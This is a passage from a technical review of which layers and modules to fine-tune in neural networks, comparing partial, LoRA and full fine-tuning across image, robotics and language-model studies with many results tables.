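| Training images | Number of blocks chosen | Number from the half nearest the input | Earliest block chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 50,000 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

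With more data, the selected sets were larger and extended closer to the input. When only one block was trained, blocks near the output did best with few images, and earlier blocks caught up as the number of images grew. This fits the earlier analysis of bias and variance, because more examples reduce the variance added by fitting extra directions. On DMLab, however, the middle blocks were best even with 1,000 examples, perhaps because its simulated scenes look so different from the photographs used in pretraining.

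### Three kinds of change in the data

Lee and colleagues looked at a different situation, in which a network has already learned a task and the data then change. They tuned it on a small labelled sample of the changed data, training one large block at a time. Comparing the best part with full fine-tuning gives:

| What changed | Dataset | Best part to train | Gain over full fine-tuning (points) |
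|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CIFAR-C (corrupted images) | First block | 2.9 |
| Inputs | ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | First block | 0.9 |
| Features | Living-17 (new subtypes of animals) | A middle block | 0.4 |
| Features | Entity-30 (new subtypes of objects) | A middle block | 1.9 |
| Outputs | CIFAR-Flip (reversed labels) | Last layer | 7.9 |
| Outputs | Waterbirds (misleading backgrounds) | Last layer | 1.9 |
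| Outputs | CelebA (hair colour linked to gender) | Last layer | 4.0 |

The best layers to tune depend on the data because each change in the data affects one stage of processing. Blurring an image alters its local patterns but not what it shows, so the early layers need to adapt. CIFAR-Flip replaces each label y with 9 − y. The images and useful features stay the same, so only the mapping from features to labels has to change. The evidence is clearest for corrupted images, reversed labels and CelebA. It is weaker for Living-17, where the gain is smaller than the standard error of full fine-tuning, and for Waterbirds, where the gain is not much larger than the standard errors.

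Retraining the wrong part of a model can result in much lower accuracy. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the first block, retraining only the last layer reached 33.7% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for retraining the first block.

Freezing layers also limited the damage from adapting without labels. Lee and colleagues tested a method that adapts the network to each test image by making its predictions on altered copies of that image more consistent and confident. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation. When updates accumulated from one image to the next, adapting only the first block raised accuracy to 49.0%, but adapting every layer reduced it to 1.8%. When they reset the weights after each image, adapting every layer worked best, at 47.8%.

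Kaplun and colleagues challenged the rule for corrupted images. They repeated the CIFAR-C experiment with a network of 12 blocks in three groups of four:

| Trained part | Average accuracy over 14 corruptions |
|---|---|
| Head only | 61.2 |
| Last group | 76.6 |
| Middle group | 80.4 |
| First group | 82.0 |
| All layers | 81.1 |
| SubTuning | 84.2 |

The first group beat the last group on every corruption, as Lee and colleagues would predict. But when the greedy search chose single blocks, it always picked one of the last two first, then added others from the beginning and middle of the network. This may be partly because later blocks have more weights, so one late block can correct more than one early block can. Early layers are the better choice if an engineer must train a whole group, but a mixture of blocks from different depths did better than any group.

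### Why training the first layer can be enough

Lee and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the head, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose the new inputs are the old ones multiplied by an invertible matrix A, with the same labels. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Changing only the head may not work, because φ can destroy information needed to predict the labels. For example, if all the features were positive and A reverses the sign of every input, all the features become zero.

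If the labels are multiplied by a number t instead, multiplying the head by t solves the task. Changing only the first layer can fail when t is negative, because a head with positive weights can't turn non-negative features into negative outputs.

These results show which layers can fit the new task, but they don't explain why full fine-tuning, which can change both layers, should do worse. The main theorem addresses this for a network without φ. The same linear rule gives the correct labels for both old and new data. Half of the new examples resemble the old data, and the other half lie in input directions absent from it.

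In a small example of the problem, a network multiplies three inputs by weights b = (1, 1, 0), adds the results and multiplies the sum by a head weight v = 1. The correct rule is the first input plus the second plus twice the third, but the old data never used the third input. Of the two new training examples, one has only the first input switched on and has the label 1, and the other has only the third switched on and has the label 2.

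| | b after training | v after training | Output for the second input alone (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Both layers | (0.67, 1, 1.34) | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Both networks fit the two training examples perfectly. When both layers train, learning the third input also increases v, and b's first weight shrinks to compensate. The second weight doesn't change, because no training example uses the second input. Full fine-tuning therefore makes the network's output for the second input wrong, although it was correct before.

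In the general proof, gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant. With probability one, the head therefore has to change for the network to learn the new directions. This change makes the output wrong in some old direction the training examples don't cover.

The tangent kernel at the starting weights does not capture this damage in the example, because the damage appears only once the kernel changes. The third feature starts at zero, so the only training example with an error gives the head no gradient, and the linearised model predicts the correct output of 1 for the second input.

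The theorem applies only when the network has a single hidden unit, the labels have no noise and there are fewer training examples than old input directions. The number of examples n must also exceed 10 d log(2/δ) to guarantee that training the first layer succeeds, where d is the number of new directions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With five new directions and δ = 0.05, that means at least 185 examples. The theorem proves that full fine-tuning leaves some error, but not that the error is large. It also doesn't cover Adam, because Adam doesn't keep v² − ‖b‖² constant.

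### Full fine-tuning can distort good features

The proof builds on Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They consider a network with good pretrained features and a new head initialised randomly or at zero. They train it on one kind of data, with no labelled examples of the kind they test it on.

Suppose the features are b = (1, 1), the head starts at v = 0, and the correct rule is twice the sum of two inputs. The single training example has only the first input switched on, and its label is 2. Linear probing sets v to 2 and gets both inputs right. Full fine-tuning reaches v = 1.25 and b = (1.60, 1), which also fits the training example but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for the second input. If linear probing comes first, it leaves no error, so full fine-tuning changes nothing.

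Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect features and a poorly matched head, full fine-tuning has some error on unseen directions at every point in training, so stopping early can't remove it. In the example, the starting kernel would not reveal this problem because the head starts at zero. The layers below the head then have kernels of zero, which makes linearised full fine-tuning the same as linear probing.

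They then tested real image networks on ten changes in the data. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Same kind of data as in training | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten changed datasets. The two exceptions were designed to resemble the training data closely. Linear probing led by 18 to 24 points on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and these three datasets account for most of the average difference. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the changed data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

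The measured feature changes support the theory only in part. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of changed images by 0.0167. In the theory, features in directions absent from the training data don't move at all, so the familiar and changed images must share many directions. Starting from a trained head reduced both movements by a factor of almost 20, which more strongly supports the claim that the head matters. Full fine-tuning could also do better on changed data when the pretrained network was weaker, because its features were less worth preserving.

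This result doesn't contradict the advice to train the first block on corrupted images. Kumar and colleagues had no labels for the changed data, so the safest choice was to preserve features that already worked. Lee and colleagues could correct the features because they had some labelled examples of the changed data.

### Did the pattern hold in other models?

The pattern carried over to vision transformers, but the advantage over full fine-tuning often shrank with better training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP transformers (pretrained on images with captions) on tissue images from a new hospital and satellite images from a new region. SGD is plain gradient descent on random batches, and ViT-L is the larger model:

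| Trained part | Tissue, SGD | Tissue, AdamW | Satellite, SGD | Satellite, AdamW | Satellite, AdamW, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Input embedding | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |

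For tissue images, where lighting differs between hospitals, tuning only the input embedding worked best with both optimisers, but its lead over full fine-tuning fell from 3.3 points with the first to 0.5 with the second. For satellite images, tuning only the last three blocks worked best in the smaller model, but in ViT-L the difference between this and full fine-tuning was within the variation between runs.

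Recent work on vision transformers has mostly compared frozen layers to find which gives the best features for a new head. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that the final layers did worse as the data moved further from the pretraining data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the same for frozen layers, but after fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. This suggests that the later layers of a pretrained model can be unsuitable for images unlike the pretraining data, but that fine-tuning can correct this. These results don't show which layers need to be trained.

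The strongest recent support for the idea comes from robotics. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained each region of a model separately and measured how far its weights moved relative to their size. Changes in appearance required the most movement in the vision encoder, while reworded instructions required the most in the language part. New objects affected both the vision encoder and the part that produces movements. For each combination of model and change, the region that moved most was the same on two benchmarks.

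These models have separate parts for images, language and movement, which makes it easier to match a change to a region than to a layer number. Knowing the most affected region also wasn't enough when several things changed at once. For the largest model, OpenVLA-OFT, success rates under a combined change were:

| Where the trainable weights went | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 |
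| Random allocation | 42.8 |
| Only the most affected region | 56.1 |
| Equal LoRA rank everywhere | 62.4 |
| LoRA ranks matched to each region's estimated need | 73.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.6 |

The four partial methods had about the same number of trainable weights. The best of them used activations and gradients from ten unlabelled observations to estimate each region's need. After the instructions changed, it succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts on a real robot arm, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning and 7 for equal ranks. When objects blocked the view of the target, it succeeded in 16, compared with 19 for full fine-tuning. Syed and colleagues found that, with the view blocked, the estimated need was spread across the vision layers rather than concentrated.

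Some changes in the data appear to require adapting the whole network. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) found that, for networks that approximate physical simulations, training only the head and normalisation weights was no better than training a new network from scratch. Training small adapters with the pretrained weights frozen came much closer to full fine-tuning, with an error on new shapes of 0.0412, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. These results come from one draw of the data.

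In language models, no position is consistently best. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B to prefer better answers and found that training the bottom layers helped a lot, while training the top layers helped only a little. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training the middle layers worked better than training the bottom or top fifth. Shao and colleagues also selected different layers for mathematics and logic tasks.

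The categories from image recognition are also hard to apply to text. In preference training, the bottom layers worked best, even though keeping the prompts and changing the desired answers looks like a change in outputs. The kind of change clearly matters, but there is not enough evidence to choose a language model's layers from a description of the task.

### Learning the choice

Some methods try to learn the trainable set without a separate training run for each candidate. AdaLoRA starts with adapters throughout the model and removes their least useful directions during training. In the combined test on OpenVLA-OFT, it reached 67.3%, which was better than equal ranks but worse than the allocation Syed and colleagues chose before training.

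*One Algorithm, Two Goals* (Chen, Yang and Wu, 2026) formulates the choice of which weights to fine-tune as a bilevel problem. The inner problem is to train the selected weights on the training data, and the outer problem is to find the selection with the lowest validation loss. Solving this exactly is impractical for a large language model because every selection needs its own fine-tuning run.

Chen and colleagues replace each run with one gradient step from a checkpoint reached after a short warm-up. The score of a single weight is

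η v G − ½ η² c G²

where G is the training gradient for that weight, v is its validation gradient, c estimates the curvature and η is the step size. The left-hand term is positive if a step that reduces the training loss also reduces the validation loss. The other term penalises steps that might overshoot. The validation loss includes a term for preserving the model's earlier abilities.

They select individual weights, but adding the scores over a layer gives a layer score. With squared loss and no preservation term, the first part of that score is η times

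Σ_i Σ_j r_i r_j g_l(x_i) · g_l(x_j)

where i runs over training examples and j over validation examples. This is the earlier speed score, measured on held-out data. Unlike rᵀKr, it can fall when a layer is added. For instance, suppose a layer has one weight, with output gradients of 2 on a training review and −1 on a validation review, and both outputs should rise by 1. The sum is −2, because training that weight would move the validation output the wrong way. But the score describes a single step, and Chen and colleagues did not test it for choosing layers.

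### Overfitting the validation set

Trying more sets of layers makes it more likely that the best score is due to luck. Suppose every set of layers for the film classifier has a true accuracy of 85%, and an engineer compares them on 200 held-out reviews. Each measurement has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 12 single layers would appear about 4 points better than it is, and the best of all 4,096 sets more than 8 points better. Networks that share most of their weights make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this overestimate. If shared mistakes accounted for three quarters of the variance, the overestimate would be about half as large, which is still comparable to many of the gains over full fine-tuning reported above.

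The same problem affects the stopping rule. Even if none of a dozen candidate layers helps, the best of them will usually appear to help a little, so a greedy search with a low threshold keeps adding layers. The threshold should therefore be higher than the gain chance alone would produce, and it can be lower with more validation data.

Kaplun and colleagues avoided exaggerated results on CIFAR-C by choosing the blocks on 1,000 training images and measuring accuracy on 9,000 others. An engineer with only a few hundred labelled examples can't set aside that many. With so little data, comparing a handful of large blocks is less risky than searching thousands of combinations, and retraining the best few with different random seeds helps detect a lucky run like the one in Pasichnyk's experiment.

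## How fixed rules compare: last layers, spread layers, all layers, attention or feed-forward

Rules such as "tune the last layers" or "put an adapter everywhere" need no kernel, gradient probe or trial run. They require different amounts of computation even when they train the same number of weights. Thinking Machines counted the main operations for a single N-by-N weight matrix: N² multiplications for the forward pass, N² to send the error signal back, and N² to compute the matrix's gradient. LoRA avoids almost all of the last N², so it uses slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning.

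The error signal has to travel back only as far as the lowest trained layer. If a pass through one layer in either direction counts as one unit of computation, training adapters in every layer of the twelve-layer film classifier takes about 24 units per step. Training adapters in only the last two layers takes 12 units forward and 2 back, which is 42% less. With adapters in layers 6 and 7, the signal travels back through seven layers, and the saving is 21%. With adapters in layers 1 and 2, there is almost no saving. Training only late layers also saves memory, because activations have to be stored only from the lowest trained layer upwards.

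Xu and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, by placing same-sized adapters in four layers at a time. Adapters near the output needed 30% to 34% less training time and about 56% less peak memory than adapters near the input. Adapters in the middle saved only 4% to 9% of the time and 9% to 18% of the memory. The same count of passes predicts time savings of about 42% near the output and 21% in the middle. The real savings are smaller, probably because some work, such as computing the output layer, is the same for every placement.

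On Qwen3-8B, training adapters in five layers near the output was 55% to 75% faster than training adapters in all layers. Using five layers near the input was still 32% to 45% faster, although backpropagation had to run through almost the whole model. This smaller gain comes from skipping the other adapters' calculations. Using fewer adapters also helps a company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one model. It can't merge all the adapters into the shared weights, and Xu and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 54% from unmerged LoRA.

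### Early, middle, late or spread out

In Xu and colleagues' tables, "top" layers are those with the highest score for correctable error. That score falls with depth, so their top layers are near the input and their bottom layers are near the output, the reverse of the usual meaning. The tables below label layers by position instead.

For GPT-2, the tasks were to turn structured data into sentences. The scores are CIDEr, a measure of how closely a generated text matches human-written references:

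| Four layers trained | Medium: DART | Medium: E2E | Medium: WebNLG | Large: DART | Large: E2E | Large: WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the input | 2.01 | 1.74 | 2.62 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 2.98 |
| Middle | 2.41 | 2.16 | 2.86 | 2.53 | 2.38 | 3.29 |
| Near the output | 1.50 | 1.66 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Spread evenly | 2.34 | 2.26 | 2.75 | 2.55 | 2.33 | 3.11 |
| Random | 2.18 | 1.96 | 2.57 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 3.25 |

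The last layers, which take the least compute to train, did worst in every column of the results table. The middle layers did best in four columns and the evenly spread layers in two. The 111% gain in the paper's summary is for the middle layers over the last layers on WebNLG, so it reflects how poorly the last layers did. The paper reports no result for adapters in every layer.

The larger models do have that baseline. These are percentages of correct answers on two sets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and on multiple-choice mathematics (MathQA):

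| Layers trained | LLaMA2-7B: GSM8K | HellaSwag | SVAMP | MathQA | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | HellaSwag | SVAMP | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five near the input | 7.9 | 87.6 | 5.0 | 22.6 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Five in the middle | 8.8 | 88.5 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Five near the output | 8.0 | 85.0 | 10.7 | 22.9 | 61.3 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 50.4 |
| Five spread evenly | 8.6 | 88.3 | 8.7 | 24.3 | 68.4 | 79.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
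| All | 20.2 | 92.3 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 70.4 | 89.3 | 59.3 | 55.7 |

Adapters in all layers scored highest in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was GSM8K on Qwen3-8B, where adapters in five early layers scored 75.8% and adapters in all layers scored 70.4%. At the other extreme, LLaMA2-7B scored 39.3% on SVAMP with adapters in all layers and between 5.0% and 10.7% with adapters in any five.

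The position labels for LLaMA2 on SVAMP may be wrong. The five layers labelled nearest the input trained slightly faster than the five labelled nearest the output, which is unlikely because training layers near the input requires backpropagating through more of the model. Xu and colleagues also found that the score ranked LLaMA2's layers differently for SVAMP than for other tasks, so the SVAMP groups may not match depth.

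Among the four positions, spreading the layers had the best record, coming first or second in 13 of the 14 columns of the two tables. This makes it a sensible choice when only some layers can be adapted. The results are weaker evidence for the coupling theory behind spreading, because four random layers beat the spread set on two of the three GPT-2 Large tasks and many of the gaps are tiny. For Qwen3-8B on SVAMP, for example, the best and worst of the four five-layer sets differ by 1.3 points, or four problems out of 300.

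### Attention or feed-forward

Engineers also have to choose which modules to fine-tune. *LoRA* started with attention, and Hayou and colleagues list conflicting later advice. A study by He and colleagues found feed-forward adapters better in some cases, while Fomenko and colleagues recommended starting with attention, then moving to the embeddings and finally the feed-forward part.

Many comparisons use the same rank for every adapter, which favours the feed-forward modules because their matrices are larger. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B this way on 110,000 programming examples in 2024. At ranks 16, 64 and 256, attention-only adapters scored lower on HumanEval than feed-forward adapters or adapters on both, and most of the gain from using both came from the feed-forward modules. At equal rank, the feed-forward adapters in Llama-2-7B have about 1.4 times as many weights as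 the attention adapters.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines compared attention and feed-forward adapters of similar size on Llama-3.1-8B. The attention adapters had rank 256 and about 250 million weights, while the feed-forward adapters had rank 128 and about 240 million. The attention adapters still learned less well, even after a search for the best learning rate for each placement. Adding them to feed-forward adapters did not improve results further.

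The result also held for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each word through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The team gave every expert its own adapter and divided the rank by eight, the number of experts active for each word, to keep the proportion of trained weights the same as in other layers. Attention-only adapters also did worse on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in both cases at their own best learning rates.

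Kunz (2024), in *Train More Parameters But Mind Their Placement*, found the same pattern on a very different task. She trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 12.5 million tokens of Icelandic web text, then asked it to summarise Icelandic radio news with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. The scores are BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning a summary is to the reference:

| Adapters | No example | One example | Five examples |
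|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Query and value, rank 32 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 55.4 |
| Feed-forward, rank 8 | 61.7 | 64.9 | 62.7 |
| Query and value, rank 1,024 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| Feed-forward, rank 256 | 65.6 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Query and value, rank 32, last two layers only | 59.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

Query-and-value adapters of rank 32 have roughly as many weights as feed-forward adapters of rank 8, and the two largest settings are also roughly equal in size. The feed-forward adapters did better in all six comparisons. The gap was widest with five examples, where the prompts were long. Kunz trained on passages of at most 1,024 tokens and suspects that this made attention less effective on longer inputs.

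Feed-forward adapters also did better than attention adapters in two other tests. In *Method comparison*, a test for Hugging Face's peft library, feed-forward adapters of rank 10 were more accurate than query-and-value adapters with the same number of weights, which scored 48.2%. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) uses adapters to store the contents of documents. In most of its settings, feed-forward adapters alone did better than adapters on all modules, and attention-only adapters were consistently worst.

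Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and checked how much reasoning ability remained. With rank-1 adapters in a 14-billion-weight model, adapting only the feed-forward part worked about as well as adapting attention too. When they adapted each of the three feed-forward matrices separately, the up-projection matched or beat the whole feed-forward part, while the gate projection and the down-projection did worse. The gate and up-projections have the same dimensions, so the number of weights can't explain the difference between them. The best kind of module also differs between studies, since the single adapter that Zhang and colleagues recommend sits on a down-projection.

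The kernel argument that the modules with the most weights matter most is harder to apply when the adapters have equal numbers of weights. Another clue is that when Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B's weights on code, the changes to the feed-forward matrices needed a higher rank to describe than the changes to the attention matrices. An adapter on the attention matrices can't change the feed-forward matrices, however high its rank.

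Attention-only LoRA can still alter the input to the frozen feed-forward blocks. Zuo and colleagues put adapters only on the query, key and value projections, then intervened on each block's output in turn. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect on predictions, and this share varied little across four datasets. The result helps explain why attention-only LoRA works at all, but it is not evidence about where an adapter would work best.

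### An exception in hybrid models

Attention-only adapters did best in Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*. They studied two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with recurrent parts that carry a running summary of the text. After training on 2,000 GSM8K problems, the accuracies were:

| Adapters | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 38.3 |
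| Attention | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| Feed-forward | 38.3 | 50.8 |
| Recurrent part | 14.8 | 46.9 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 14.8 | 49.2 |
| All three | 37.5 | 50.4 |

The attention adapters did better than the feed-forward adapters despite having about a fifth as many weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B and less than half as many in Falcon-H1. But the test used only 128 to 256 problems, so the lead in Qwen3.5-0.8B was two to four correct answers. Each setting had one run, and all runs used the same learning rate.

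The results of combining adapters in Qwen3.5-0.8B are also strange. Attention and feed-forward adapters each raised accuracy by about nine points on their own, but using both halved it, and adapting the recurrent part as well brought it back to 37.5%. Borobia and colleagues argue that training did not fail, because scores on the other tests stayed normal and the drop recurred after training on other data. A learning rate that is too high for some combinations could also produce this pattern, and a few runs at lower rates would test this.

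*Auto-Features* (2026) found no such damage in a larger model of the same family, Qwen3.5-4B, trained to recognise car features in text. Adapters on all 200 modules scored 64.54%. Leaving the recurrent layers' own projections without adapters gave 64.49% with 30% fewer trained weights. Both versions adapted the feed-forward part of every layer. The evidence therefore supports freezing the recurrent projections in hybrid models, which reduces the number of trained weights and avoids possible damage, but it is too weak to justify choosing attention over the feed-forward part.

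### When the last layers are enough

Fine-tuning the last layers worked poorly in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but some tasks only require changing how the model expresses an answer. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) studied one such task, keeping a model's output in the intended language. When the instructions were in English and the question in another language, Qwen-3-32B often answered correctly but in English.

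To find which layers set the output language, they applied the output layer to the activations of every earlier layer and identified the language of the resulting words. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55 of 64, even when the prompt contained no English. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages also had very similar activations in the middle layers, but the activations began to differ again after layer 55.

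They then fully trained only the last few layers on 2,500 business questions in five languages, with written-out reasoning. (The main text gives two layers as the best number for Qwen-3-32B and the appendix gives three.) The tests covered other subjects. "Language" is the percentage of responses in the intended language, and "task" is accuracy, or an overlap score for XQuAD, a reading test:

| Test | Language: before | All layers | Last layers | Task: before | All layers | Last layers |
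|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one language throughout | 65.6 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 90.5 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics, English instructions | 6.8 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 57.0 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| General knowledge, English instructions | 8.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 60.5 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| XQuAD, one language throughout | 81.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 55.5 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| XQuAD, English instructions | 11.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 53.5 |

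Training only the last layers, about 5% of the weights, fixed the language as well as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning was still two to four points more accurate on mathematics and general knowledge. The language result matches the image experiments with changed labels, where the last layer was also the best part to train.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Tamo and colleagues checked the middle layers after training and found that the similarity between languages was virtually unchanged. This result was almost guaranteed, because frozen layers below the lowest trained layer give the same activations for the same prompt. As a control, they trained randomly chosen layers, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 2%. Random layers do reasonably well in most other studies, so something probably went wrong in those runs, perhaps because the same learning rate of 0.00001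 was used for every set of layers. The comparison with full fine-tuning is more informative.

The Icelandic experiment also favours late layers when the adapters are on the query and value matrices. Placing them in all 16 layers lowered the five-example score from 64.0 to 55.4, while placing them in only the last two raised it to 65.4. But feed-forward adapters of rank 32 in every layer reached 67.4, and they also scored higher with one example and with none. Kunz could therefore avoid the drop by adapting the feed-forward modules instead of restricting the adapters to the last layers.

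For refusals, by contrast, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that the middle layers worked best. In a 48-layer model, adapters in layers 17 to 32 matched adapters in all layers on mathematics and science and did slightly worse on programming. Adapters in layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 gave a worse balance of safety and reasoning. Their "late" set, layers 25 to 40, shares eight layers with the middle set, and they did not test the last eight layers on their own.

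### Why some studies need adapters everywhere and others need one

The results on how many adapters to use seem to conflict. Thinking Machines recommend adapting every layer, and this was necessary for LLaMA2-7B on SVAMP. But Zhang and colleagues found that a single adapter did as well as or better than LoRA on every layer on several benchmarks, and the activation-based method LS-LoRA matched the results of adapting every layer while adapting only a fraction of them.

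Much of the conflict may come from learning rates. As with the single adapter, placements that share a learning rate can receive different amounts of training. If all 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B are equally sensitive, an Adam step on five of them changes the output about a sixth as much as a step on all 32.

Training the model less, by tuning only five layers, can help or hurt. LLaMA2-7B had a lot to learn on SVAMP, so five layers may have been too little training. Qwen3-8B had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which Thinking Machines give as a reason for avoiding Qwen models in some experiments. It may have had more to lose than to gain from training on GSM8K, in which case less training would do less harm. This is a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues report no score for the untuned model and no learning rates. Trying a learning rate several times higher for the five layers, and a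 lower one for all layers, would test it.

The choice of learning rate can reverse a conclusion about forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method is run at the rate at which it learns best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced this result on GPT-2, then added lower rates and used the same optimiser as in pretraining. Under those conditions, for any given LoRA model, full fine-tuning could produce one that learned more and forgot less. A lower rate may likewise give adapters in every layer much of the retention that people attribute to training fewer layers.

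The same caution applies to *GAIN* (2026), which trained GPT-2 Large on eight domains in turn. At rank 8, adapters on all four attention projections caused 21.6% forgetting, compared with 11.7% for adapters on the output projection alone. Adapting all four caused more forgetting at every rank and learning rate tested. But at any given learning rate it also trained the model more, so the comparison doesn't show how much forgetting each placement causes for the same amount learned.

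LoRA's results also depend on how much information the adapters can store. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per weight, and estimate that a typical dataset holds at most about one bit per token. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of code, which by that estimate could hold up to 20 billion bits. Rank-256 adapters on every layer have about 640 million weights, enough for only 1.3 billion bits. After this training, LoRA scored 22.4% on HumanEval and full fine-tuning scored 26.3%. On the 110,000 programming examples, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning's 49.7%.

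Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity, because each attempt provides only about one bit of information: whether the answer was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters in every layer, with three million weights in total, learned as well as full fine-tuning. By the same count, Zhang and colleagues' single adapter, with 1.2 million weights, would also be enough, though the count doesn't show whether it would learn as quickly.

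Too little training is the more likely cause of LLaMA2's collapse on SVAMP, because limited capacity can't explain it. The usual training split has 700 short problems, and even rank-8 adapters on two modules in each of five layers could store over a million bits.

The studies also measure different things. Thinking Machines used log loss in their supervised experiments and made one pass through the data, so the model had not seen each batch before. Log loss reflects every detail of the new data, including its style and phrasing. A benchmark counts correct answers and often tests abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. This is how Aletheia could have a clearly higher loss than LoRA on all layers but similar benchmark scores. Loss is more useful when the goal is for the model to absorb new material. It doesn't show whether the model has kept its old abilities, so checking those requires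 benchmarks that test them.

### Which comparisons are fair

Researchers comparing modules or layer positions should train the same number of weights in each case. They can't do this when comparing few adapters with many unless they change the rank, but they should at least tune the learning rate for both.

| Comparison | Trained weights matched | Learning rate tuned for each placement |
|---|---|---|
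| Thinking Machines: attention or feed-forward | Yes | Yes |
| Kunz: attention or feed-forward | Roughly, at some ranks | No, but other rates made little difference |
| Biderman and colleagues: attention or feed-forward | No | Not stated |
| Borobia and colleagues: parts of hybrid models | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues: early, middle, late or spread | Yes | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues: five layers or all | No | Not stated |
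| Tamo and colleagues: last layers or all | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: one adapter or all | No | Only for the single adapter |

The evidence is strongest for placing adapters in feed-forward rather than attention layers, because the best-controlled experiment agrees with several independent ones on different tasks. No comparison of tuning a few layers with tuning all of them is as well controlled. Few studies repeat their runs. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, sampling error from the choice of problems alone gives accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points, and randomness in training adds to that. Single-run differences of one or two points, which are common in this literature, are therefore not a good reason to choose one placement over another.

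For new knowledge or skills, the best-supported default is an adapter on the feed-forward modules of every layer. Adding attention adapters rarely helps much and rarely hurts, so using both is also reasonable. The rank should grow with the dataset, and the search for a learning rate can start at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, the ratio Thinking Machines found across 14 models.

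If serving costs limit the number of adapted layers, adapting evenly spaced layers is safer than adapting a block at one end. If training memory is the limit, adapting only late layers saves the most, but accuracy is likely to be lower unless the task mainly changes the form of the answer, such as its language or the meaning of its labels. If the model already does the task well and the main aim is to preserve its abilities, adapters in a few layers may be enough, provided they beat adapters in every layer trained at a lower learning rate.
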